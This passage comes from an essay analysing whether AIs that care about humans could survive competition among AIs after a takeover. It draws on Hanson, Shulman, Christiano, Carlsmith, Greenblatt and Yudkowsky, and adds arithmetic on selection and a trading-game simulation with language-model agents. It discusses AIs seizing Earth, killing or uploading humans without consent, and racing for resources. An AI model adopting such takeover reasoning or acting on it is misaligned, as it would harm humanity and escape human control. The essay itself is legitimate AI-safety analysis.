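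In Hanson's paper, a colony that launches too early sends too few seeds and its line dies out, so selection does not simply favour whoever burns resources fastest. If the risk per light-year is constant, frontier colonists wait to launch until growth at their oasis starts to slow. They also put a great deal of resources into protecting their seeds. If only one plain seed in a trillion would arrive, halving the risk per light-year would let one in a million through, so it would be worth using up to a million times the resources on each seed. The burning in the paper's title is a side effect of colonists at the front using whatever supports fast growth, ignoring the rest, and not caring what happens to an oasis after they leave.

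Frontier selection may not decide what happens elsewhere. Hanson (2008) notes in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, a later version without the mathematics, that a lineage can stay competitive even if it occasionally leaves a few colonists behind. Selection works only weakly against this habit. Those who stay can develop their oasis, and he assumes that capturing a developed oasis would take more resources than it yielded. Earth would be at the center of the expansion, and frontier colonists would have no reason to return. If Hanson's assumption about capture holds, AIs that looked after humans on Earth could fall behind at the frontier and still keep the planet.

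Hanson himself claims only at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions will apply well to at least 5 percent of our descendants.

### What the arguments assume

All of these arguments apply only if there are several independent reproducers. A single AI whose copies all share its goal could stop at 1,000 agents if more would not serve that goal, and no rival would take the unused hardware. Two willing copiers for each kind of job may be enough for the wage argument to work. But Hanson assumes that enough ems are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organized to avoid competing, as passages from *The Age of Em* reproduced by Econlib show.

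The arguments also depend on goals differing at the start or changing between generations. Bostrom thinks at least some people alive today would happily copy themselves and give up leisure if they could upload, so his population is varied from the start, unlike exact copies of a single AI. In Hanson's space race, small differences in speed also matter only after a great many generations. *Space races*, a study of rapid settlement, contrasts his short flights with a model of long-range colonization, where there are few generations and competition might lead to different strategies.

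The wage argument does not require property to be insecure, and the loans that pay for new copies depend on enforceable contracts. Theft matters only for whether eudaemonic agents would keep what they already own. According to Bostrom, even a general war might not wipe them out, because some could join the winning side, and advanced minds might be able to commit permanently to an alliance. In Hanson's model, property rights are missing only for unclaimed oases, where they would be hard to enforce against seeds that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light.

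Only the space race needs an open frontier, and it ends when there is nothing left to claim. A closed frontier pushes wages lower, because the population can no longer spread into new territory.

### Who could secure property or limit copying

The main reply is that secure property or an agreed limit on copying would remove the pressure. An AI that safely owns its hardware can live on it indefinitely without taking a job or making a copy. A limit would also protect AIs that lack secure property. If the agents in the first example had agreed to stop copying at 10,000 agents, each would have had 100 units a day, and 200 a year later.

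*AI Rights for Human Safety*, a law review article, proposes letting AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages, in the hope that trade would make conflict with humans less attractive. Today, human courts and police would enforce these rights. After a takeover, humans could no longer do so, and the AIs would have to enforce them themselves. Assadi names three conditions that could in principle stop unwanted competition: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a large advantage for defenders. Bostrom's remedy, a singleton, is a world government in a broad sense.

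Coordination among several AIs is harder. A family of copies could decide together how many members to have, as Hanson suggests, but if it alone limited its numbers, other families would take the work. An agreement between families faces what Assadi calls a commitment problem. Suppose two powers agree that the stronger has a 60 percent chance of winning a war and divide the disputed resources accordingly. Nothing then stops the stronger power from using its larger share to demand more. The powers could put up deposits that they would lose if they cheated, or build machines together to enforce the deal. Some writers expect AIs to prove their good faith by showing each other their code, but Assadi is not convinced, because the inner workings of neural networks may be as hard for AIs to read as human brains are for us.

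If colonists could defend themselves well enough, nobody would need an agreement. Those with other goals could even put off pursuing them until they were safe, as Shulman suggested.

Even if property were secure, a million AIs might all want humans to exist in the distant future, yet each might leave the expense to the others because it thinks its own contribution makes almost no difference. The AIs would need some way to make everyone contribute. Bostrom describes this problem for eudaemonic agents, and it applies equally to humans.

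Any limit in space would also have to start early. Hanson argues in his 2008 essay that while the home system is still growing and innovating quickly, it can send richer and more advanced expeditions to overrun colonists who break the rules. Once growth at home slows and technology stops improving, it can no longer catch those who left first and fastest.

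## Whether agents with other goals can expand as fast as pure expansionists

In Hanson's space race, a star goes to whoever reaches it first, whatever they want it for. An AI that plans to fill its territory with happy people could therefore race as hard as one that only wants to spread, and create the happy people afterwards. If this works, its goal could survive the competition.

### Eudaimonians and Locusts

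To make this argument, Shulman imagined his Locusts competing with a neighboring civilization, the Eudaimonians, that begins to colonize an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to turn star systems into large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. Shulman argued that they would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they could expand at close to top speed until they reached the most distant accessible galaxies, and only then use resources for welfare.

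The Eudaimonians' goal would add very little to what their probes carry. A probe that builds more probes at each star needs an AI, star maps and a library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). Instructions to create good lives at the end might add a billionth to that. Data storage is a small part of a probe's mass, so Shulman guessed that the instructions might slow the journey by a trillionth. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would be less than four light-days behind the Locusts after ten billion light-years. Uneven distances between stars and collisions with meteorites would matter far more. The probes could also leave out the details and carry only an instruction to obey later orders.

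Waste is a bigger problem for the Eudaimonians, because Locusts behind the frontier might dismantle whole solar systems to give the leading probes a tiny boost. Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would do the same for as long as it noticeably increased their final territory, and would stop as the universe filled up. Volume grows with the cube of distance, so most of the territory comes late. A civilization that burned everything it reached in the first half of its expansion would still have seven-eighths of the total. If it kept burning for 90 percent of the time, it would have 27 percent left, and after 99 percent only 3 percent. The value of copying the Locusts therefore depends on how long burning resources keeps making the probes faster.

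One reader replied that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human that patient.

### What a late start or a lower speed costs

A civilization that expands at a constant speed *v* for a time *T* fills a sphere of radius *vT*. If it starts *d* later and has to stop at the same moment, the radius is only *v*(*T* − *d*). The fraction of the volume it loses is

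$$1-\left(1-\frac{d}{T}\right)^3\approx\frac{3d}{T}$$

For a delay of one year in a billion, the loss is three parts in a billion. A thousand years of deliberation would lose three parts in a million, and a million years about 0.3 percent. The formula treats space as static, but distant galaxies are receding from us. Their recession also ends the race, because it puts everything beyond the nearest few billion light-years or so out of reach.

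The formula also assumes that nobody else wants the territory. If an equally fast rival starts ten light-years away and both travel at nearly the speed of light, a one-year delay cuts the late starter's share from 50 percent to 45. Far from both homes, the share is about

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1-\frac{vd}{D}\right)$$

where *D* is the distance between the two starting points. The border between them is roughly a cone, and the rival's early lead narrows the late starter's side of it all the way out. After a delay of ten years, the rival's probes reach the late starter's home before it has launched anything.

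A lower speed is worse because the gap keeps growing. If one civilization is slower by a fraction ε, the border bends around it and eventually closes into a sphere of radius about *D*/(2ε). The table shows what the slower civilization gets if the two start ten light-years apart, the race ends at ten billion light-years, and every star belongs to whoever arrives first.

| Speed disadvantage | Slower civilization's share |
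|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 49.96% |
| One in ten billion | 46% |
| One in a billion | 12.5% |
| One in a hundred million | 0.01% |
| One in a hundred | A sphere about 500 light-years in radius |

Shulman's estimate of a trillionth is therefore small enough to be safe over these distances, but the Eudaimonians would lose most of their territory if the disadvantage were a thousand times larger. He accepted that any speed penalty would be too much if the universe had unlimited room.

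AIs that shared a solar system after a takeover would start at most light-hours apart, so even smaller differences in speed could matter, but so could small differences in departure time. If the Eudaimonians' probes were a trillionth slower but left a week earlier, they would stay ahead for about 19 billion light-years.

This gives an advantage to agents that do not stop to think. A commenter on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's talk *Can Goodness Compete?* (July 2025) warns that a race to launch probes could disadvantage those who want to reflect first, and make it harder to put safeguards in place everywhere. Agents could launch at once and send orders later, as Shulman suggests, but they would have to trust their probes to obey.

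### Copying a competitor's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) suggested that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous one that gains them a similar amount of flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. The term "strategy-stealing" comes from a mathematical proof that the second player in certain games has no winning strategy, because if one existed, the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use it too.

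If unaligned AIs control 1 percent of the world's resources, the humans who control the other 99 percent can split into 99 groups with 1 percent each. Each group copies the AIs' strategy, so by symmetry the humans should end up with 99 percent of the influence. The same reasoning applies after a takeover, when AIs that care about humans compete with AIs that do not.

Christiano started from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*, which is about games in which interchangeable players divide a fixed total. In such a game, a coalition with 99 percent of the players can expect 99 percent of the total, but a minority has no comparable guarantee. In one example, the players who choose the most popular action share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees on one of 100 actions, each outsider has a one in 100 chance of picking it. The outsiders together then expect at most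 1 percent of the prize, even if they are nearly half the players. So AIs that care about humans can rely on this argument only if they hold most of the resources.

Christiano considers the assumption a plausible default, not something he has proved, and lists eleven ways it could fail. One is that unaligned AIs may be easier to build than aligned ones. That matters less once AIs are in charge, but several of the others depend on what the agents want:

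- An AI that cares about living humans has a weak point. A rival that wants only paperclips can threaten to release a plague, and the first AI has no equivalent threat to make in return.
- A group with 1 percent of the resources could threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The other 99 percent can't copy this if they want the world to survive.
- An agent that doesn't mind whether the world is destroyed can use productive but risky technologies that a more cautious agent would avoid.
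- Agents with simple, explicit goals may find it easier to agree on a compromise and act as one.

Christiano thinks recklessness is probably a small problem, because it seems much easier to cause extinction on purpose than by accident. He is less sure about threats, which he can imagine being a serious problem.

### When the goal itself is a handicap

In his talk, Carlsmith asks more broadly whether goodness can survive competition at all. He distinguishes work from the values that direct it and from the things those values concern. For example, parents who are not good at fighting can hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, the parents' values direct it, and the children benefit. Humans could likewise become useless as workers while AIs that care about them compete successfully. Carlsmith is confident that human labor will not be competitive with advanced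 AI in the long run, but he thinks whether human values will be competitive is an open question.

Carlsmith also separates two ways competition can go wrong. One is negative-sum conflict, in which everyone ends up worse off than they could have been. For example, two countries build weapons because each fears the other, although both would rather spend the money on something else. Since all sides in such a conflict would gain from an agreement, he is fairly optimistic that advanced agents could solve many of these problems.

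Locusts are harder to deal with because they do not regard the waste as a loss. Carlsmith imagines burning a newly reached galaxy for a 1 percent increase in speed towards the next one. An AI that wants paperclips would hate to do this, so it could make a deal with an AI that wants happy people. A Locust would gain nothing by saving the galaxy. If the boost were available, the Eudaimonians would have to either burn galaxies they wanted to keep or refuse the boost and end up in the last row of the table above, with a territory much smaller than our own galaxy.

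In ForeCast's podcast interview *Consciousness and Competition (with Joe Carlsmith)*, he adds that the Eudaimonians would be in a weaker position in any negotiation, because the Locusts know that a race would hurt them less than the Eudaimonians and can demand more for agreeing to stop. The Eudaimonians also can't count on outsmarting the Locusts, since a civilization has to be highly intelligent to build the best spaceships.

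Carlsmith's other examples overlap with Christiano's. Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal. The most competitive society may also depend on suffering that good agents would not accept. Agents that don't mind whether their successors share their values save the resources that other agents use to protect their own values.

Carlsmith admitted in the Q&A after the talk that his method is "a little cheat-sy", because he can choose whichever rival goal would do best against the good one. It would be surprising if no possible goal had an advantage, so the argument depends on whether a goal with that advantage arises and gets enough resources to compete. He does not think the rival has to be a pure Locust, however, because competition also favours agents that come to value growth slightly for its own sake. He calls this a "gradient towards locusts".

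### Whether Locusts could take what others hold

Carlsmith concluded that the best futures would need substantial limits on competition, at least from Locusts. A commenter replied that completely unrestrained Locusts might reduce the future's expected value by only about 20 percent. The commenter gave about an 80 percent chance that defense beats attack in space. Interstellar distances are so large that whoever reaches a star first could protect it with a small fraction of its resources, unless an attacker sent far more.

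The 20 percent figure is a judgment rather than the output of a model. It is based on the assumption that everything is lost if attack has the advantage and nothing is lost if defense does. This is probably too pessimistic about the case where attack has the advantage, since some defenders might still hold out or make peace. It is too optimistic about the other case, because defense protects only the stars an agent has already reached. If burning galaxies made the Locusts 1 percent faster, they would take nearly all the unclaimed stars without fighting anyone.

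The commenter acknowledged two further dangers. The most efficient large structures in space might be easy targets because they could not change course quickly enough to dodge. Someone might also be able to trigger vacuum decay, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy whatever it reached. The commenter gave about a 40 percent chance that this is possible, but left it out of the estimate because nobody gains resources from it. If vacuum decay is independent of the losses already estimated, including it raises the expected loss from 20 percent to at most 52 percent. The upper figure assumes that someone always triggers vacuum decay if it is possible.

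Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him defense has the advantage. If it doesn't, Eudaimonians have to keep building weapons to match the Locusts', and the Locusts have no reason to agree to a limit.

### Goals that cannot wait

Shulman's Eudaimonians are ideally patient. An agent that cares less about the distant future has a reason to stop expanding earlier. If its territory grows with the cube of time *t*, the proportional growth rate is 3/*t* per year, which falls over time. If the agent discounts benefits by 1 percent per year and must switch all its territory from growth to use at the same time, it does best to switch after about 300 years. With a discount of one part in a billion per year, it would wait three billion years. It could also use up territory behind the frontier while its leading probes flew on, but this would leave less support for the probes.

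Even a patient agent cannot postpone some goals. An AI that cares about the people alive at the time of the takeover has to keep them alive during the race, whatever resources that takes. An AI that only wants humans to exist eventually could let those people die without giving up its goal, by storing their genomes or brain scans and creating new humans in the last galaxies it reached. Christiano thinks that storing people and reviving them later could work, though he says most people would be very unhappy with a world where this became necessary.

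A goal that forbids certain means of growth can permanently reduce how much territory an agent holds. If an AI refuses to create workers that suffer, for example, its lineage may grow more slowly and so hold less territory when the unclaimed space runs out, even if borders are secure from then on. If the rule also slows its probes, it could lose almost everything beyond its nearest stars to faster rivals. Refusing to break promises, on the other hand, might help an AI find allies and trading partners.

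### What competition would select for

If all agents expand at full speed and postpone everything else, their fitness does not depend on their final goals, so the covariance between goals and fitness in the Price equation is zero. AIs that want human welfare, mathematical proofs or paperclips would keep their initial shares, apart from luck. Competition would still favour agents that are patient, are willing to use any means, and have nothing a rival could threaten. These traits may be more common with some final goals than with others, just as accuracy correlated with longer answers in the arithmetic market. AIs that care about living humans are at a disadvantage because they cannot postpone helping them and because rivals can threaten those humans.

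Postponing a goal also means that selection does nothing to preserve it. Fish in dark caves can lose their sight over many generations, partly because damage to their eyes no longer puts them at a disadvantage. Similarly, an AI lineage that lost the goal it was expanding for would compete no worse than one that kept it. Concern for humans would last only if the AIs copied and redesigned themselves carefully enough to preserve it.

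The agents grow equally fast only until some of them start to pursue their final goals. If no territory is left to claim and they can defend what they hold, this does not put them at a competitive disadvantage. If territory keeps becoming vacant, as on Chassang's farms, the first agent to divert resources from growth begins to fall behind. Each may then wait for the others to stop expanding, and humans could wait forever for help from an AI that sincerely intends to give it later.

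## How much a small concern for humans would cost its holders

An AI that cares about living humans has to support them while its rivals put everything into growth. Giving up a tenth of its growth would leave it far behind, but giving up a billionth might make no noticeable difference. How much growth it gives up depends on what it does for humans and how much it owns at the time.

### The price of daylight

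Suppose AIs have surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, and those that care about humans leave a gap so that Earth keeps its daylight. Earth has a radius *R* of about 6,400 kilometers and lies at a distance *d* of about 150 million kilometers from the Sun, so it receives this fraction of the Sun's light:

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2}\approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

Earth receives a little under half a billionth of the Sun's light. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky compares asking a superintelligence to leave a gap in its solar collectors for that light to asking the businessman Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion.

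The effect on competition takes only a few lines of arithmetic, which is a rough illustration and not a published result. Call the AIs that care about humans carers, and suppose their growth rate is lower than everyone else's by a fraction *c*. While the others grow by a factor *G*, the carers grow by $G^{1-c}$. The ratio of carers to others therefore changes by a factor of

$$\frac{G^{1-c}}{G}=G^{-c}$$

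Growth can speed up or slow down along the way, as long as the carers' rate is always lower by the same fraction. Take *G* to be 10²², very roughly the growth from one star to all the stars that an expanding civilization could reach. If the two groups start out equal, they end up like this:

| Fraction of growth given up (*c*) | Carers' final size, as a percentage of the others' |
|---|---|
| 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (Earth's daylight) | 99.999998% |
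| 0.001 | 95% |
| 0.01 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 0.6% |

The losses in the upper rows are small because growing by a factor of 10²² takes only about 73 doublings, so a slight disadvantage has little time to compound. Carers would have to give up about one part in 73 of their growth to end up half as large as the others. If we count each doubling as a round of selection, the selection coefficient *s* is $1-2^{-c}$, or about 0.7*c*. For Earth's daylight, *s* is three parts in ten billion.

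Probes racing for unclaimed stars are an exception, since being slower by one part in a billion could lose them most of the territory. But leaving a gap for Earth does not slow probes that have already departed.

### While Earth is most of what the AIs can reach

Humans need a fixed amount of energy, not a fixed percentage of what the AIs own. Suppose the carers set aside an amount *e* for humans and grow only from the rest. If they start with resources $R_0$, then by the time the others have grown by a factor *G* the carers have

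$$e+(R_0-e)\,G$$

For large *G*, the carers' total is smaller than the others' by a fraction of about $e/R_0$. Setting aside a fixed amount forever therefore has the same effect as starting with that much less. Carers that start with the Sun's whole output lose half a billionth of their final size by leaving Earth its sunlight, while carers that start with only twice what they set aside lose half of theirs.

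The dangerous time is therefore the beginning, when the AIs are still on Earth. Human civilization uses about 20 terawatts of power, and sunlight reaches Earth at about 174,000 terawatts. An AI economy that started at 20 terawatts and doubled ten times would use about 20,000 terawatts, equal to more than a tenth of that sunlight. If the power came from fusion, the waste heat would warm the planet by roughly 10°C. To avoid this, AIs that cared about humans would have to build more slowly or move their industry into space before they were ready.

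If this halved the carers' growth rate during their rivals' first ten doublings, the carers would grow 32-fold while the rivals grew 1,024-fold. The carers would then be about 3 percent of the rivals' size, and that ratio would persist even if both groups grew equally fast afterward. The rivals would need about 34 more doublings to use the Sun's whole output.

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organization Redwood Research estimates that keeping humans physically alive would slow an industrial expansion by probably less than a month and very likely less than a year. He thinks the AIs would give up well under a billionth of the resources they will ultimately reach.

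That figure is for all the AIs together. A single AI that waits a month while its rivals continue loses far more. The delay leaves it about 6 percent smaller than an otherwise equal rival if industry is doubling every year, and half the size if industry is doubling every month. Greenblatt lists a race between AIs that cannot coordinate as one of the cases in which a small concern would not save humans. Paul Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover, because a few days' lead gains almost nothing for AIs as a whole but could win one of them a much larger share.

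AIs that care about humans might also find that the resources they need are in places where people live. The forum post *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) recounts its author's experience playing Factorio, a video game about building up industry on an inhabited planet. The only oil in sight lay under a native colony, and finding another field took the author a lot of time. The example illustrates why scruples slow a player down most before there is room to go elsewhere, though a game is not evidence of how AIs would behave.

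Even 3 percent of the reachable universe would support far more humans than have ever lived. The early loss matters mostly because it leaves the AIs that care about humans weak when they may have to defend Earth or bargain over it.

### Cheaper ways to keep humans

Carers could also save resources by changing what they preserve. They would give up the most by leaving the Sun intact for Earth's sake. *On eating the sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth, and that the theoretical limit on a computer's speed is proportional to its energy, most of which is in its mass. For an AI that wants matter for computers, the Sun's matter is therefore worth much more than its light.

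An AI population could instead take the Sun apart and light the Earth with fusion lamps. Over a billion years, lamps that gave the Earth as much light as the Sun does now would burn about four trillionths of the Sun's mass.

Moving people into shelters off the planet's surface would take even fewer resources. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts, or about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, would keep all of humanity alive. If crops grown under lamps turned 1 percent of the electricity into food, the total would rise to 80 terawatts. That is still a negligible share of the Sun's output, but it is four times the power humanity uses now. Shelters would therefore do little to help carers early on, when ordinary farms can use the sunlight that already falls on fields.

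Storing people as data would immediately free the whole planet for other uses. Greenblatt guesses that keeping humans only as uploads might take about a trillionth of the AIs' resources, or even less. Preserving Earth's environment would take more than keeping people alive in shelters, but he thinks it would still probably take less than a billionth of the AIs' resources.

People disagree about whether a stored person has survived. Greenblatt counts an upload as survival if the person agreed to it or would accept it after reflection, and as death otherwise. He also counts it as death if an AI rewires people into very different people without their informed consent. In the forum discussion of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, one reader suggested that an AI might upload people without asking because it thought it knew what they would want after a month's thought. Greenblatt replied that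 he expects much of the effort to keep humans alive to come from a wish to respect their preferences, and that keeping their bodies alive would not take much more.

Competition could affect what AIs count as human survival. In the first ten doublings, a lineage that regards a stored brain scan as a living person can use all of Earth, so it would outgrow one that insists on keeping farms and cities for humans, even if both sincerely wanted humans to survive. Once each controlled a whole star, reserving a billionth of its resources for humans rather than a trillionth would hardly affect its growth, but by then the more permissive definition might already be the common one.

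### Whether an AI with a tiny concern would spare humans

Most of the debate is about whether AIs would have such a concern and act on it. Christiano estimates that an AI could gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing humans. With so little to gain, he argues, even a very weak preference for or against human survival would decide what the AI did. He also thinks the selection pressure against such small amounts of kindness is trivial, so whether AIs have them depends on how their minds form. The arithmetic above supports his view for AIs that already control a star, but not for AIs racing to fill the Earth.

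Greenblatt originally guessed about an 85 percent chance that AIs would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, including cases where someone else, such as an alien civilization, would reward them for it. He gave about a 20 percent chance that a small motivation would not be enough. Besides races, his reasons include impatience, since an AI might treat a month's delay as a loss of more than one part in a million. An AI might also never get around to helping. He notes that human organizations almost never do well at pursuing tiny priorities unrelated to their main work.

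Yudkowsky's 2024 essay answers a narrower claim than the arguments above, though it is often read as a reply to arguments like these. Some people claim that Earth will be safe because the solar system is so large that superintelligent AIs won't need Earth's share. Yudkowsky answers that AIs that don't want to spare Earth won't do so just because they would give up little. Similarly, Arnault could easily afford $77, but he won't spend it on a stranger's project merely because he is rich.

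Yudkowsky also doubts that humans could buy their sunlight. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but this does not guarantee that the weaker side earns enough to live on. If an AI can make more with Earth's sunlight than humans can offer for it, the AI does better by taking the sunlight. Even if humans did produce something useful, the AIs that care for them might not gain enough to make up for the help they give. Lo and Zhao note that a lineage that helps humans sacrifices some of its own reproduction, while all its competitors may share the benefits of a thriving human population.

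Yudkowsky agreed with his opponents that an AI would need to care only "by a very tiny fraction to spare us", according to the *Transcript* of a question session with the podcast Bankless. But he thinks that building in a tiny amount of the right concern is as hard as building in a full amount. He compares it to asking for a computer that usually runs an old operating system and occasionally runs Windows 11. Someone would still have to write all of Windows 11.

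Yudkowsky and Nate Soares develop this objection in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Suppose an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want". Its other preferences might lead it to edit those people first. It might grant every wish without safeguards until someone wished for humanity's destruction, or decide that nematodes are people too and build a paradise for them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many forms slight concern could take, not as predictions. If they are right, a lineage could keep its concern through every round of competition without benefiting humans.

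Another dispute is about what it means to care slightly. One reader of the *Notes* pointed out that a billionth of the reachable galaxies could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 percent of their fruit budget on apples. Similarly, an AI might mildly prefer a world with humans but still choose the extra galaxy. Greenblatt replied that he meant a different kind of caring, in which an agent willingly gives up a billionth of what it owns even after learning that it is extremely rich.

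A reader of Redwood Research's version of the post gave an example that shows how much this matters. Suppose an AI gains 1,000 points for each star it can use and loses one point for each human it kills. Killing eight billion people would lose it eight billion points, far more than the solar system is worth to it. But it would give up at most eight million stars to spare them. If sparing them meant losing ten trillion stars, which is a billionth of 10²², it would kill them, while an AI that cared in Greenblatt's sense would willingly accept that loss.

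A tiny concern for humans would also have to compete with other tiny concerns. Yudkowsky remarks that Arnault would run out of money before he could spend $77 on each of three billion random things. Similarly, an AI that honored a hundred million small concerns, each slowing its growth as much as leaving Earth its daylight, would give up 4.5 percent of its growth. By the formula above, it would end up a tenth the size of its rivals. Competition could then favor AIs that ignore minor commitments, and concern for humans could disappear along with the rest, much as accuracy did in the arithmetic market.

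Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In a reply, he gave about a 35 percent chance that AIs would care enough, for their own reasons, to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on keeping humans alive. He also raised to about 35 percent his estimate of the chance that an industrial expansion would kill more than half of all people or do something equally bad to them. These are personal judgments, and neither side can measure how much a future AI would care.

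### When chance and changes of mind matter more than selection

By the earlier rule of thumb, luck outweighs selection when a disadvantage *s* is well below 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of individuals that reproduce in each round. Suppose *N* stays fixed and half of these individuals are carers. From a formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1962, the probability that the carers eventually replace everyone else is

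$$\frac{1}{1+e^{Ns}}$$

With no disadvantage, the carers' chance is 50 percent. With *s* at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, it is still almost exactly 50 percent in a population of a million, but it falls to 39 percent in a population of a billion and 1 percent in a population of ten billion. So even the disadvantage of leaving Earth its daylight could eventually eliminate the carers if enough AIs reproduced independently, although it would take billions of rounds.

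Copies with the same weights can all fail together, so *N* may be closer to the number of independent lineages than to the number of AIs. With only a thousand such lineages, luck would outweigh any disadvantage much smaller than one in a thousand. Because luck favors neither side, carers' chance of winning would then be close to their share at the start.

Changes of mind can also reduce the carers' share more than selection does. If a fraction *u* of the carers' descendants lose their concern in each round, through retraining or persuasion for example, the ratio of carers to others falls by at least *u* as well as by *s*. If *u* is one in a million, this loss is about 2,200 times the effect of giving up Earth's daylight, and it would halve the carers' share in about 700,000 rounds even if caring put them at no disadvantage. An AI in this position would protect humans better by making its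 goals more stable than by finding a way to feed people with fewer resources.

Uncaring AIs could also acquire a concern for humans. If they did so as often as carers lost it, at a rate of one in a million per round, the carers' share would settle at about 49.99 percent. Selection alone would push that share towards zero, but these changes would be frequent enough to cancel almost all of selection's effect.

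### After growth ends

Competition can continue after growth stops. Hardware wears out and agents shut down, and if other AIs can bid for the vacated places, there will be repeated rounds of replacement long after the 73 doublings.

At a disadvantage of 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per round, the ratio of carers to others halves about every 1.5 billion rounds. That takes 1.5 billion years at one round a year, about four million years at one a day and 2,900 years at one a minute. Stars last for billions of years, so even the slowest of these rates could eventually matter. Humans would lose the carers' support as soon as the remaining carers could no longer protect them, even if the carers never disappeared completely.

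*Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* predicts that this will happen much sooner. In its scenario, many partly aligned AIs at first agree to treat Earth as a protected zone. Once they have used up all the other matter in the solar system and sent probes to claim the rest of the universe, the most acquisitive lineages have the advantage, and ordinary humans die out, perhaps 10 to 80 years after the transition to AI. The author stresses that AIs may run hundreds or thousands of times faster than humans, so a single year could hold many generations.

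If the carers' only disadvantage is the loss of Earth's daylight, they would decline slowly even at one round a minute. Starting at 99 percent of the population, they would take almost 40,000 years to fall to 1 percent. For them to fall that far in 50 years, their disadvantage would have to be about one part in three million per round, nearly 800 times as large.

A crowded economy could easily magnify the competitive disadvantage of caring about humans. Suppose each AI needs 99.9 percent of its income to keep running and spends the rest on winning vacated places. Leaving Earth its daylight still takes only 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the carers' income, but as a fraction of what they can spend on competing, it is a thousand times larger. With one round of replacement a minute, their share would fall from 99 percent to 1 percent in about 40 years. The post's timescale is therefore possible, but it requires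 both very fast replacement and AIs that live close to subsistence.

How the carers divide the burden matters even more. If a billion lineages shared the Sun's output equally, the sunlight reaching Earth would equal 45 percent of one lineage's share. A lineage that gave up that much alone would soon disappear, but if a million carers split the loss equally, each would give up less than a millionth of its share. A single lineage that owned a million stars could supply Earth's sunlight without noticeable loss.

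The larger worry in the post is that a lineage with the resources of many stars might simply seize Earth, rather than replace its inhabitants gradually. It takes only one acquisitive lineage to start the process. The post accepts that intelligent AIs could foresee this and agree to prevent it, but only if enough of them still cared about something besides growth when they made the agreement. It would help that sparing Earth takes few resources. An AI that refused to contribute would save so little that even a mild penalty, if the others reliably imposed it, would leave it worse off than the AIs that cared.

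## Whether AIs could enforce concern for humans on one another

Without a ruler, AIs would have to penalize one another for neglecting humans. In Chassang's farming economy, which humans no longer control, the farmers can do this by refusing to trade with offenders.

### The farming game

Half the farmers grow barley and half grow hops. At the start of each round, every farmer chooses between two kinds of seed to plant. Each barley farmer then meets a random hops farmer, and each reads the other's principles before accepting or refusing a trade. Brewing takes both crops, so if either refuses, neither gets any beer. Finally, each farmer decides how much of its beer to give to humans and how much to use in competing for vacant farms.

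In the mathematical version every harvest has the same size. A farmer that sends a share *s* of its beer to humans has fitness

$$f = (1-s)\times P(\text{both partners accept})$$

Its selection coefficient relative to a selfish farmer that trades equally often is also *s*. But a farmer that nobody trades with cannot grow, however little it gives away.

### Why simple rules unravel

Altruists, who share half their beer and trade with everyone, have no defense against selfish farmers, which trade just as often and invest more.

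Enforcers share half and refuse to trade with anyone who doesn't share, so a lone selfish farmer finds almost nobody to trade with. But enforcers are vulnerable to a newcomer that shares without checking whether its partners do. They have no rule against trading with it. It does as well as the enforcers when everyone shares, and better when some farmers are selfish, because it can trade with those farmers too. If its descendants become common, selfish farmers can survive by trading with them.

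Adding a rule against partners who don't check leaves a similar gap, because nobody checks whether partners follow the new rule. Chassang proves that every finite chain of such rules has this gap. A farmer that drops the last rule in the chain never does worse than the farmers that keep it, so nothing pushes the population back to its original state. Chassang also shows that an all-selfish population is stable, which makes it the likely outcome, though this does not prove that the population must collapse.

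Norm enforcers refuse to trade with anyone whose rules are weaker than their own, and this refusal is one of the rules they require of others. In a population of 990 norm enforcers and ten selfish farmers, a norm enforcer meets another norm enforcer 99 percent of the time and invests half its beer, so it invests an average of 0.495 units a round. A selfish farmer trades only when it meets another selfish farmer, so it invests an average of 0.01 units. The norm enforcers expand about 50 times as fast, and the selfish farmers die out. If the ten farmers instead shared but were willing to trade with everyone, they would invest only 0.005 units, because the norm enforcers would refuse them too.

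The same rule works against norm enforcers when they are rare. Ten norm enforcers among 990 selfish farmers would invest 0.005 units each, while each selfish farmer would invest 0.99. Norm enforcers win only while the selfish share of the population is below (1 − *s*)/(2 − *s*), which is one third when norm enforcers give away half their beer.

### What happened in the simulation

Chassang tested whether these rules would hold among language-model agents that rewrite their own principles by running 100 farms for 100 rounds, with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna making every decision. In each round, 40 farms changed hands. Enforcers refused partners who did not commit to returning at least 40 percent of their beer, and norm enforcers also refused partners who were not selective themselves. The table gives averages over ten runs for each starting list.

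| Starting principles | Share of beer sent to humans | Units of beer sent to humans | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76% |

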